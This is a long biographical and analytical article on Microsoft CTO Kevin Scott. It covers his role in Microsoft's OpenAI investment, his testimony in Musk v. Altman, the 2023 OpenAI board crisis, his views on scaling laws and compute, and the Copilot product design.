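# Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, on AI scaling, OpenAI and AI risk

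## Kevin Scott and Microsoft's decision to back OpenAI

Kevin Scott is an American software engineer who has been Microsoft's chief technology officer since 2017. He grew up in rural Virginia, did graduate research on compilers (programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run), and then worked at Google, at the mobile advertising company AdMob and at LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought in 2016. He hosts the podcast *Behind the Tech*. He is best known as a main architect of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that developed ChatGPT, to which Microsoft has committed $13 billion.

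Most of Scott's arguments about AI concern large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can write, answer questions and code. Training is the computation that builds such a model, and inference is the computation done each time someone uses it. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Scott argues that larger models continue to bring worthwhile gains. His view relies on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. His critics expect diminishing returns, where each additional unit of spending brings less improvement than the last. He also wants AI to assist people rather than replace them. Microsoft calls such an assistant a copilot because the user stays in charge of the task. An agent uses software tools to carry out a task of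 many steps by itself. On safety, Scott favours careful release to the public, with a red team (testers who try to make a system misbehave) working before and after release. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Scott's argument for paying an outside laboratory to build such models has had the largest consequences so far. He came to it slowly, and much of the written record is now public.

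### Scott's doubts in 2018

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk among its founders and donors, and ran its research on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft won its business in 2016 by offering $60 million of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for $10 million. OpenAI was then trying to beat professional players at the video game Dota 2. In August 2017 its co-founder Sam Altman asked Microsoft for far more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices.

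Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) describes the executives' email replies, which run to January 2018. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, though he thought the laboratory was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or partners. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, thought the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million in new revenue. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

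Altman tried again, proposing a partnership around Xbox and offering to share technology in return for sponsorship, but Scott was unmoved. He admitted to Nadella that he did not know what Microsoft would get for more Azure credits. In January 2018 he complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips on which most AI models train, according to court filings examined by the Seattle news site GeekWire. His argument for paying anyway was that OpenAI was recruiting well and gaining influence among researchers, and that if Microsoft refused, OpenAI's people might leave for Amazon and disparage Azure on the way out. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* quotes this passage at length. Scott was not sure that avoiding this outcome was worth the price.

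Scott raised a different doubt two months later, on 7 March 2018. After learning that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, he wrote to Nadella and others: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He added that he could not imagine they had paid to gather machine-learning talent in an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers showed the email to a jury eight years later.

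Scott's later accounts of this period are warmer. He visited OpenAI that same March and came away impressed by the staff and their sense of purpose, according to Charles Duhigg's history of the partnership in the *New Yorker* (December 2023). In 2024 Scott dated his conviction about AI to the middle of 2017. He could have believed in the technology, liked the people and still thought the deal a poor one. But the emails are better evidence of what he thought at the time, and they show no wish to invest. His 2019 explanation also suggests that he became convinced later than 2017.

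### The June 2019 email and the first billion

That explanation is in Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), an email exchange dated 12 June 2019. Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Confino's *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024) reported on it as a sign of how much Microsoft feared its rivals. Redactions cover two of the exhibit's four pages and parts of the others, but the legible text forms a coherent argument.

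Scott was interested in OpenAI and Google's two laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, because the scale of their ambitions was forcing changes in data centres, chips, networks and the software that developers write models with. He had been "highly dismissive" of the laboratories while they competed to produce the most impressive game-playing program, but admitted, "That was a mistake." He began to take them seriously once they used the infrastructure they had built for games to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

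His evidence was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Although Google had published the design, Microsoft took about six months to train a copy because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started, so Scott calculated that Google had gained a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. He could already see the effect in Google's products. Google Search had jumped 10 percentage points on one question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good".

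Scott thought money alone would not close the gap quickly. Microsoft had very able machine-learning people in its Bing, vision and speech groups, but the core deep-learning teams inside those groups were small and had grown used to modest goals. Even with new resources they would have to learn to work at scale, and Microsoft was "multiple years behind".

Google published BERT in October 2018, so the worry Scott describes here can hardly have taken hold before then. The legible part of the email shows that Microsoft was behind and that the trouble lay in infrastructure. That is a reason to act on a large scale, but it does not explain why Microsoft should choose OpenAI. Nadella made that connection the same day, when he forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this" and why Microsoft's infrastructure staff would then have to deliver.

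In a confidential memo to Microsoft's board, also from June 2019, Scott and Hood asked for $1 billion to invest in OpenAI. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead on its own training systems and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He said building a programme alone would be "time-consuming and risky" given Microsoft's gaps in experience and talent. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, as GeekWire reported from the trial exhibit. The idea is that a cloud company learns what to build from its most demanding customer. Microsoft had no customer comparable to Google's own laboratories, and OpenAI would fill that role, pushing Azure hard enough to reveal which chips, networks and data centres the next models would need. Scott had resented OpenAI's demand for GPUs in January 2018, but by the time of the memo that demand was a large part of why he wanted to invest.

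Gates disagreed. Nadella recalled in a deposition that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should build the capability itself rather than bet so heavily on another company. To Scott, the six months spent copying BERT, a published model, showed that the in-house route was too slow. Someone on Gates's side could answer that a company learns to train models by training them, and that relying on another company's skill would leave Microsoft just as dependent later. Nadella said that he and Scott drove the decision because they judged OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives.

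The board approved the investment, and the companies announced the deal in July 2019. Microsoft got exclusive rights as OpenAI's cloud provider, a commercial licence to its technology and an option to invest a second billion. It invested in a new capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and left control with OpenAI's nonprofit board. Hood told colleagues that the cap was higher than the value of 90% of public companies, and she doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure.

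Within six months the partners had built a supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. This is strong evidence for Scott's claim about speed, but evidence for Gates's worry emerged later. *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from training its own models above a certain size. Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft hired in 2024 to build in-house models as insurance, said the limit had confined his group to small ones. Microsoft has since negotiated an end to the restriction, and Suleyman expects to need two to three years to catch up with the leading laboratories.

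### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI had taken his donations for a charity and turned the charity into a business that enriched its leaders, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach of a charitable trust. He sought up to $134 billion. Scott's donor email was useful to Musk because it suggested that Microsoft had seen the problem before it invested.

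Scott took the stand in Oakland on Wednesday 13 May 2026, the last day of evidence, as Daily Journal's *Microsoft CTO testifies as OpenAI defense rests in Musk lawsuit* (2026) records. He testified that his email had raised the practical question of whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue the commercial plans it was pitching. Microsoft and OpenAI were both behind Google, OpenAI had just moved its computing there, and he feared the talks would be "a big distraction". The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and Microsoft board member, not Musk. Later in 2018, over dinner with Altman and the retired Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, he learned that Hoffman was investing in the new for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board. For Scott, that settled the question his email had raised. At the same dinner he heard about the capped-profit structure,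 which he had never seen before and found "surprising and interesting".

Scott had testified that when he wrote the email, he did not know whether OpenAI released its technology as open source. In a short cross-examination, Musk's lawyer produced an earlier message in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, had told Scott that OpenAI had been sharing its work openly as a basic tenet. Scott confirmed that he had received it. Asked whether Microsoft had checked the deal against nonprofit law, he said he did not know, because others handled the legal work.

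The explanation about Hoffman is plausible and consistent with the dinner. The rest of Scott's account is harder to reconcile with his email, which mentions donors' ideology and "an open effort" and so seems to question the mission as well as standing. Still, noticing a possible problem in March 2018 falls short of knowingly helping someone commit a wrong. Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, testified that the company's normal checks before investing found no conditions attached to Musk's money.

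The court never settled the point. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed along with the others, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. On the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not rule on the allegations. Microsoft welcomed the decision. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and vowed to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The judge suggested that he would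 struggle there, because when a time limit runs out is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

### The November 2023 board crisis

The trial also revealed Scott's part in the five days when Microsoft nearly lost its bet on OpenAI. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on that board and no say in the decision. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Scott wrote that weekend that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck".

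According to Duhigg, Microsoft's executives then drew up three plans. Plan A was to support Murati and work with her to get the board to reverse its decision or at least explain it. If that failed, Plan B was to use Microsoft's leverage, including money it had pledged but not yet paid, to bring Altman back and change the board. Plan C was to hire Altman and his best colleagues and in effect rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft. For Plan C, the company prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and estimated that absorbing the staff would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella announced the offer to Altman on the Sunday night. When most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow him, Scott wrote on X that Microsoft had a role for each of them, if they needed one, at matching pay.

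The offer made the threat to resign credible, since nobody who signed was risking a salary, and the board relented. On Tuesday 21 November Altman texted Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. Scott responded to one name with a "strong strong no". The name was redacted in the court's first release of the thread, but GeekWire reported that an unredacted copy shown at the trial identified Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene because of her ties to a competitor. Scott also proposed several candidates, called the former Airbnb executive Belinda Johnson "great", and offered to quit for six months and take a seat himself, adding that he was not really serious.

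Musk's lawyers presented these messages as proof that Microsoft steered a charity's board. Nadella replied that Altman had started the conversation and that the board was free to ignore the advice. The appointments don't fully support either account. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, later became a director, but Larry Summers joined at once even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him too risky.

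Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, argued that the old board was doing its job when it dismissed Altman. OpenAI's founders had given the board a duty to put the mission ahead of investors, and it could not carry out that duty if it could not rely on what its chief executive told it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in her deposition that she and a fellow director, Tasha McCauley, had no advance notice of ChatGPT and found out about it from social media. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed", but she thought it showed that OpenAI's way of making decisions that affected the mission was inadequate. In a 2024 podcast interview, she said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. Altman said that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology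 and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

Nadella told the court that the directors' handling of Altman's dismissal was "amateur city" and that he never got a specific reason for it. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors Nadella had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said that he did not think safety had been the problem and that OpenAI needed a board mature enough to keep the company from blowing up. Scott explained the dismissal to colleagues as a falling-out between two people. In an email of 19 November, published by Internal Tech Emails (2026), he wrote that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had been increasingly at odds with Altman, his boss.

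Nadella's complaint about procedure is hard to dispute. The directors gave Murati less than a day to prepare and never made a public case while it could still have helped them. Whether their distrust of Altman was justified is a separate question, and neither Nadella nor Scott was well placed to judge it, because billions of dollars depended on Altman's return.

### The partnership's terms in 2026

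According to Kahn, the episode left Nadella shaken and convinced that he had to hedge. Microsoft and OpenAI have loosened their agreement twice since. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a more conventional one, in which the nonprofit keeps a minority stake. The conversion needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company and OpenAI's commitment to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing work.

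The second change came on 27 April 2026, as the trial opened. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published, its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may sell on any cloud, though its products still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap.

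The companies also removed the AGI clause. Under the original terms, Microsoft would have lost access to later models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The clause was one of the nonprofit's few means of withholding its most powerful systems from an investor. The 2025 agreement let an independent panel decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and protected Microsoft's rights until 2032 whatever the panel decided. Since April 2026, the payments have also continued regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

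By the end of March 2026 Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it promised OpenAI, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). Wetter testified that total spending connected with OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, would pass $100 billion by June 2026, against about $9.5 billion of direct revenue up to March 2025. Income has since risen steeply, reaching $10 billion in a single quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Hood's 2019 guess about where the money would come from looks sound, although much of that income depends on OpenAI remaining able to pay its cloud bills.

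Microsoft no longer relies on OpenAI alone. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and it uses Anthropic's Claude models in its Copilot products. By July 2026 it was moving to a mix of in-house and outside models, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026), and its quarterly results included a $3.2 billion gain on the Anthropic stake.

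## His claim that larger models keep paying off

Microsoft's spending on OpenAI rested on a forecast that models would keep improving as they grew. By the summer of 2024 many people doubted this forecast, because no model released after GPT-4 had improved on it as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Scott responded that July in *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, saying "we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale-up".

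Scott's argument begins with cost. He once ran the team at Google that predicted which advertisements people would click. The system made a great deal of money but could only predict clicks, so Google could not spread the cost of training it over other products. Each new use of machine learning needed its own data, experts and procedures. A large language model can translate, judge the tone of a review and do many other jobs, so the cost of one training run is shared among them. Scott also saw the models becoming more general as they grew, which meant a company could justify a training run too expensive for any single product to support.

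He also trusted OpenAI's forecasts. The lab had a theory of how ability would rise with scale, and its early experiments had matched its predictions. In *How a 3 Trillion+ Company Thinks About AI*, a talk posted in December 2025, he described Microsoft's 2019 investment as paying "a billion dollars to turn over the next card", meaning to test the theory once more. He told Sequoia that GPT-3 and GPT-4 both performed as forecast.

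OpenAI's published evidence for this is narrow. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used much smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to predict GPT-4's final error at guessing text. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on part of a set of programming problems, but acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to forecast.

Scott attributed the apparent lull to the years it takes to build supercomputers. In his account, each new frontier model is a "sample" from an exponential curve, and the samples arrive only every couple of years. In between, people see small gains and conclude that progress has slowed. This may be right, but it makes his claim hard to refute between releases, because the lull looks the same whether the next model will be good or disappointing. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott Thinks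 LLM 'Scaling Laws' Will Hold Despite Criticism* argued that things scale until they don't, and that past success does not reveal when they will stop. Scott did not claim to know how good the next model would be, only that it would almost certainly be cheaper and less fragile at the tasks where current models fell short.

He therefore advised developers to design products so that they can plug in the next model when it arrives. Teams inside Microsoft had tuned GPT-3 until it scored 3% better on some benchmark at slightly lower cost, and celebrated, but GPT-4 then made their work pointless. The advice is sound even for someone who rejects the forecast, because making a model replaceable takes little extra work.

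### What a scaling law predicts

People who argue about diminishing returns often measure different things. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), OpenAI's Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained many models and measured each one's error in predicting the next piece of text. The error fell roughly as computing power raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. For a model that starts with an error of 4, an arbitrary figure, the rule gives:

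| Training compute | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| 1× | 4.00 |
| 10× | 3.57 |
| 100× | 3.18 |
| 1,000× | 2.83 |
| 1,000,000× | 2.00 |

The first tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by 0.43, and the next reduces it by 0.39, although it takes ten times as much compute. Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. The scaling law predicts these shrinking reductions, and they occurred throughout the years when scaling was succeeding.

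The philosopher Toby Ord works out how steep this is in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy is defined as one divided by the error, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew that fast. Better algorithms reduce the resources needed for any given accuracy but don't change the shape of the curve. A one-line note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, proposes keeping the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, a model that used ten times as much compute and cut the error by 11% would not show diminishing returns.

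Scott was talking about usefulness and price. Ord estimates that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute. Under the 2020 formula, each step lowers error by about 19%, and nobody would pay billions for that reduction alone. Customers paid because the models could do things earlier ones could not. Ord accepts that financial returns may scale far better than error, and that companies can keep going as long as each model earns enough to pay for the next. The dispute is therefore about how much usefulness a given drop in error adds, which scaling laws do not specify.

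### Changes in the claim, 2024 to 2026

Scott has repeated the claim for more than two years, but his wording has changed. In May 2024 he told Ben Thompson, in a conversation published with Stratechery's *An Interview with Satya Nadella About Aligning Microsoft and AI*, that he did not think the industry had approached diminishing returns on scale. His July claim was also about scale. On 10 September, in the transcript Microsoft's *Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology* (2024), he said AI was "demonstrably not" at diminishing returns in how capable systems could get. He added that GPT-4 had become 12 times cheaper per token (a word or part of a word) since its launch. That benefits users, but he credited it to better hardware and tuning, so it does not support his claim about larger models.

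He also told the investors to expect exciting releases before the end of the year. Two days later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's charts showed that o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rose both with more training and with more computation while answering. This supported Scott's September remarks better than his July ones, because the improvement came from teaching a model to reason and letting it run longer.

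In March 2025 Scott was more explicit about where scaling might end. In an interview with the venture capital podcast 20VC, available in Chinese as *微軟首席技術官Kevin Scott談AI世界中價值的流向* (2025), he said he expected a limit eventually, when making a model slightly smarter would cost too much in computation to be justified. He could not yet see that limit. In *The Middle Innings of AI*, he called 2025 the first year of a new phase with "a deep focus on efficient scaling". In the talk posted that December, he even spoke of the benefits of scale conditionally, saying that "if" it still brought serious returns, he did not see how open-source projects could pay for it as well as commercial ones.

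At a Cisco conference in February 2026, recorded in *Systems & AI* (2026), Scott said again that the capability of AI's underlying infrastructure had not reached diminishing returns, and that events had moved faster than he had predicted. But by June he was emphasizing what he calls the "capability overhang", meaning that models can already do more than people use them for. Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality* reports him telling developers that the obstacles to deployment would not disappear "just as a function of scaling up an AI model". This complicates his argument from usefulness, because if customers cannot use what today's models can do, much of the value of a better model will arrive late.

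### Gary Marcus, Toby Ord and the evidence since 2024

Two years before Scott's interview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws are observed patterns that may stop holding, as Moore's law did for chips, and that predicting words better is not the same as understanding them. He expected large models to stay unreliable until researchers combined them with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

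In November 2024 Marcus wrote in his newsletter that diminishing returns had been confirmed. The Information had just reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the 2020 scaling laws described this stage.

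OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Ord puts its training compute at about ten times that of GPT-4. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, its standard model, and stopped offering it to them within five months. This looks very much like the limit Scott described to 20VC, where a somewhat smarter model costs too much to be worth running, and it appeared at about the time he said he could not see one. The limit need not be permanent, since a model that is too expensive to run on one generation of chips may be worth running on the next.

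Ord thinks computation at inference has replaced pretraining as the main source of progress. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) separates two effects of training models to reason. The models give better answers at a given length of reasoning, and they learn to reason at much greater length. Ord attributes most of the improvement to the extra length. This matters economically because a company pays for training once but pays for long reasoning every time someone asks a question.

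Ord argues that each tenfold increase in pretraining now adds less practical value, though he does not think the scaling laws have failed. In early 2026, almost three years after the original GPT-4, he noted that OpenAI's leading model had taken only about twice that model's training compute, by outside estimates. xAI had scaled pretraining further than anyone but had roughly the fifth-best model.

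Whatever lay behind the reports of late 2024, AI in general did not level off. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 then recorded a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. Marcus's narrower point, that better word prediction would not be enough by itself, has held up better, because recent systems owe much to reasoning and software tools.

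The index cannot show how much of the rise in capability came from larger training runs. Even before reasoning models, scale was only part of the explanation. Ord cites Epoch AI estimates that training compute was growing fourfold each year, while better algorithms annually cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together these amount to a twelvefold annual increase in effective compute, about 40% of it from algorithms. Scott could reply that reasoning also takes more computation, to train and to run, and that it works better when the pretrained model is stronger. That is a fair defence of a broad claim about computing power, but his July 2024 claim was about returns on scaling up models. The evidence for that claim is mixed, and GPT-4.5 counts against it.

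### Supercomputers, chips and power

Microsoft announced the first supercomputer it built for OpenAI in May 2020. It had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores, and Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful in the world. In November 2023 a newer Azure machine called Eagle, with 14,400 of Nvidia's much faster H100 chips, ranked third on the Top500 list of supercomputers.

At Microsoft's Build conference in May 2024, Scott compared the systems to sea animals instead of giving figures. As he and Thompson recalled for Stratechery, the first system was a shark, the next was an orca, and the one then training a still unnamed model was a blue whale. The comparison gave a vivid sense of the spending but didn't show developers how much better the new model would be.

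By then inference was already a large part of Microsoft's computing. Bill Coughran, a Sequoia partner, suggested to Scott that it would soon dwarf training. Sequoia's summary attributes that forecast to Scott, but he responded by explaining how the two differ. He said a training site is a capital project that takes years, while a company can try a better chip or cooling system for inference by swapping some racks. He therefore expected more competition and faster improvement in inference. In February 2026 he said that Microsoft's most ambitious teams, the ones limited only by how many coding agents they could keep track of, spent about $150,000 a year on inference, and he could not see how demand would fall.

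Cheaper computation makes larger models affordable. Scott told Sequoia Capital that Nvidia's A100 chip gave 3 to 3.5 times the performance per dollar of its predecessor, and that the H100 brought nearly as large a gain. Part of the gain comes from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, which use less memory and let a chip perform more operations at once. Eight months later he said that a new generation usually brings about a twofold improvement, with luck, and that software had contributed more. He therefore saw DeepSeek R1, the cheap Chinese model that alarmed investors in early 2025, as the continuation of a familiar trend.

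Microsoft also designs its own chips. In October 2025 Scott told CNBC that the company wanted to run mainly on them in the long term, though Nvidia had offered the best value for years. When asked four months later whether Azure might become 99% Microsoft chips, he stressed its "gigantic" fleets of Nvidia and AMD hardware and said Microsoft would deploy whatever was most cost-efficient.

Power and construction are harder to speed up. Scott told 20VC that he wished people could pour concrete and extend electricity grids faster, and in 2026 he still expected computing to be scarce for some time. The shortage shows that customers want more AI than Microsoft can supply at current prices, but not necessarily that they want larger models, because long reasoning and heavy use of agents take up the same chips.

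### Running short of data

Scaling laws assume that the supply of text grows with computing power, but Scott concedes that it no longer does. He said in the talk posted in December 2025 that the largest models are well past the point where enough natural text exists to pretrain them, so laboratories add a great deal of synthetic data, generated by other models.

Scott regards the shift from quantity to quality in training data as healthy. He says a language model makes "the world's crappiest database", and that companies that want facts should use a search engine. He thinks training text should teach a model to reason. Microsoft's small Phi models, described in its paper *Textbooks Are All You Need*, did well when trained on carefully chosen and synthetic text. But there is no inexpensive way to measure what a particular piece of text is worth. The direct test is to train a model with it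 and again without it, which is extremely expensive to do for small pieces of text. Scott thinks many owners of data overestimate its value.

Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it. A laboratory can generate programs, confirm that they compile and run, and train on those that pass. Thompson asked about the large area of ordinary work where no such check exists. Scott answered that universities turn people into experts with a finite set of textbooks and exercises, so a good enough curriculum should do the same for a model. He then mentioned a bet that a computer, probably with human help, would prove the Riemann hypothesis before a mathematician did. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

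He was right. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026. That is an impressive result for a prediction made when many people thought progress was fading, but it leaves Thompson's question open, because a proof is the kind of work that can be checked. Scott had already moved towards Thompson's side in his June 2026 talk, where he said that coding agents improve so fast because they get quick feedback. He said this will not carry over automatically to fields such as particle physics, where each experiment needs expensive equipment and expert labour.

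### Scott's warning about speculative spending

In May 2024 Scott told Thompson that he would spend more on data centres if he could, and that there was "relatively little downside" to having too much computing power. Two months later he warned Sequoia's partners that "lots of speculative dollars" were going into infrastructure research, and that this would probably end as many earlier booms had.

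The two remarks are compatible, because Scott was worried about companies building frontier models that do roughly what existing ones do. He said a start-up that thinks it needs its own frontier model is like one that designs a phone and an operating system to sell an app. He wanted spending to follow inference, since heavy use means that products have found customers. He admitted to having "all kinds of bias" about how many frontier models the world needs. Microsoft sells access to these models, so it gains if fewer companies build their own.

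The test he proposed applies to Microsoft too. Each time he spoke about demand between 2024 and early 2026, it exceeded Microsoft's supply. This is good evidence that the data centres built by then were needed. It is weaker evidence that sites opening years later will be needed, because their value depends on future prices and on how much computation future models need.

### What Scott means by AGI

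Scott has said much less about AGI than OpenAI's leaders have, even though Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended for years on when AGI arrived. At the Goldman Sachs conference in 2024, his host asked whether current models were on the path to AGI or whether the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, would have to change fundamentally. Scott didn't answer directly. He saw no sign that progress was about to stall for lack of a new idea, but he hoped the transformer would not be the last important discovery. He said the human brain, which he called a "20-watt AGI machine," already proves that something better is possible.

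Ord similarly takes the human mind as evidence that far more efficient ways of learning exist. Scott's phrase does not match OpenAI's definition, though, because no single human brain outperforms other people at most kinds of paid work. Scott seems to mean general intelligence of roughly the human kind, which is a lower standard. He also told 20VC that he did not necessarily believe AI could scale without limit into something beyond prediction.

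## AI as an assistant: products, programming and jobs

Scott told Sequoia Capital in July 2024 that Microsoft wanted to build "assistive, not substitutive" technology for people doing mental work. One practical reason was that a rough frontier model becomes useful sooner when a product team narrows it to one kind of task, because a very general assistant has trouble taking precise actions by itself. Another was that someone who has to answer for an assistant's mistakes will decide that it doesn't work and won't try it again "for a good long while".

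Both reasons for Microsoft to begin with assistants depend on models being unreliable, so they weaken as models improve. Scott's more lasting reason, from his 2020 book about rural America, concerns who benefits from AI.

### GitHub Copilot

In 2019 Dario Amodei, then a vice-president at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, asked a GPT model to finish a partly written program, and it did so almost at once. When Scott and Mira Murati heard, they were somewhat anxious but mainly thrilled, because they had been looking for a use of AI that people would pay for. They needed a Microsoft division willing to sell a tool that was sometimes wrong.

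They took it to GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft had bought in 2018 and left largely independent. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, wanted it. The site's users already worked around errors in each other's code, so he thought they could cope with a fallible tool if GitHub made clear that they couldn't fully trust it.

His staff considered several names, including Coding Autopilot. Friedman, an amateur pilot, thought this wrongly implied that the tool would do all the work. He preferred Copilot, after the colleague in the cockpit whose suggestions a pilot usually takes and sometimes ignores. Scott loved the name. "It trains you how to think about it," he said.

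Before the 2021 launch, executives elsewhere in Microsoft protested that the tool's errors would damage the company's reputation. Friedman overruled them after what he recalled as "a huge fight". GitHub later charged $10 a month, and within a year annual revenue passed $100 million.

GitHub Copilot's success fits Scott's reasoning closely. It did one job for experts who could judge its output, and a bad suggestion usually wasted only a few seconds. Office workers can seldom check output so easily. To catch an invented figure in a summary, they have to read the original document, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing.

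### The Copilot stack

Scott turned the name into a general design. At Microsoft's Build conference in May 2023 he described a "Copilot stack" that outside developers could use to make their own assistants. It has three layers:

- The front end is the part the user sees, often a chat box. It takes the request and displays the answer.
- The orchestration layer prepares the request for the model. It filters out harmful material, adds standing instructions about how to behave, and looks up relevant documents so that the model can answer from them instead of from memory. Developers call this last step grounding.
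- The bottom layer contains the foundation model and the cloud computers that run it. A developer can rent a model such as GPT-4, adjust one with further training, or supply an open-source one.

Plugins connect the stack to other services, letting a copilot fetch live data or take an action such as making a booking. Microsoft adopted OpenAI's plugin format, so developers could write one plugin for both ChatGPT and Microsoft's copilots.

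Scott demonstrated the design with an assistant that publicises his podcast. One model transcribed an episode, a small open-source model found the guest's name, and a Bing search supplied a biography. GPT-4 then wrote a social media post and DALL-E made a picture. A plugin could post the result on LinkedIn once the user approved it. This approval step made the program a copilot rather than a simple agent.

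### From assistants to agents

In March 2025 Scott told 20VC that AI agents remembered too little of their earlier work and mostly handled one request at a time. He expected their memory to improve greatly within a year, and hoped that by then people could delegate longer tasks to them, as they would to a colleague. In May GitHub released a coding agent of this kind, which works in the background and submits its changes for review.

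Microsoft (2025) announced "the era of AI agents" at that month's Build conference. In his keynote, Scott argued for an "open agentic web", in which any company's agents could use any website or service through shared standards. The main standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created to connect AI systems to data and software. A profile of Scott on prometheusroot compares MCP's role in his plan to that of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages.

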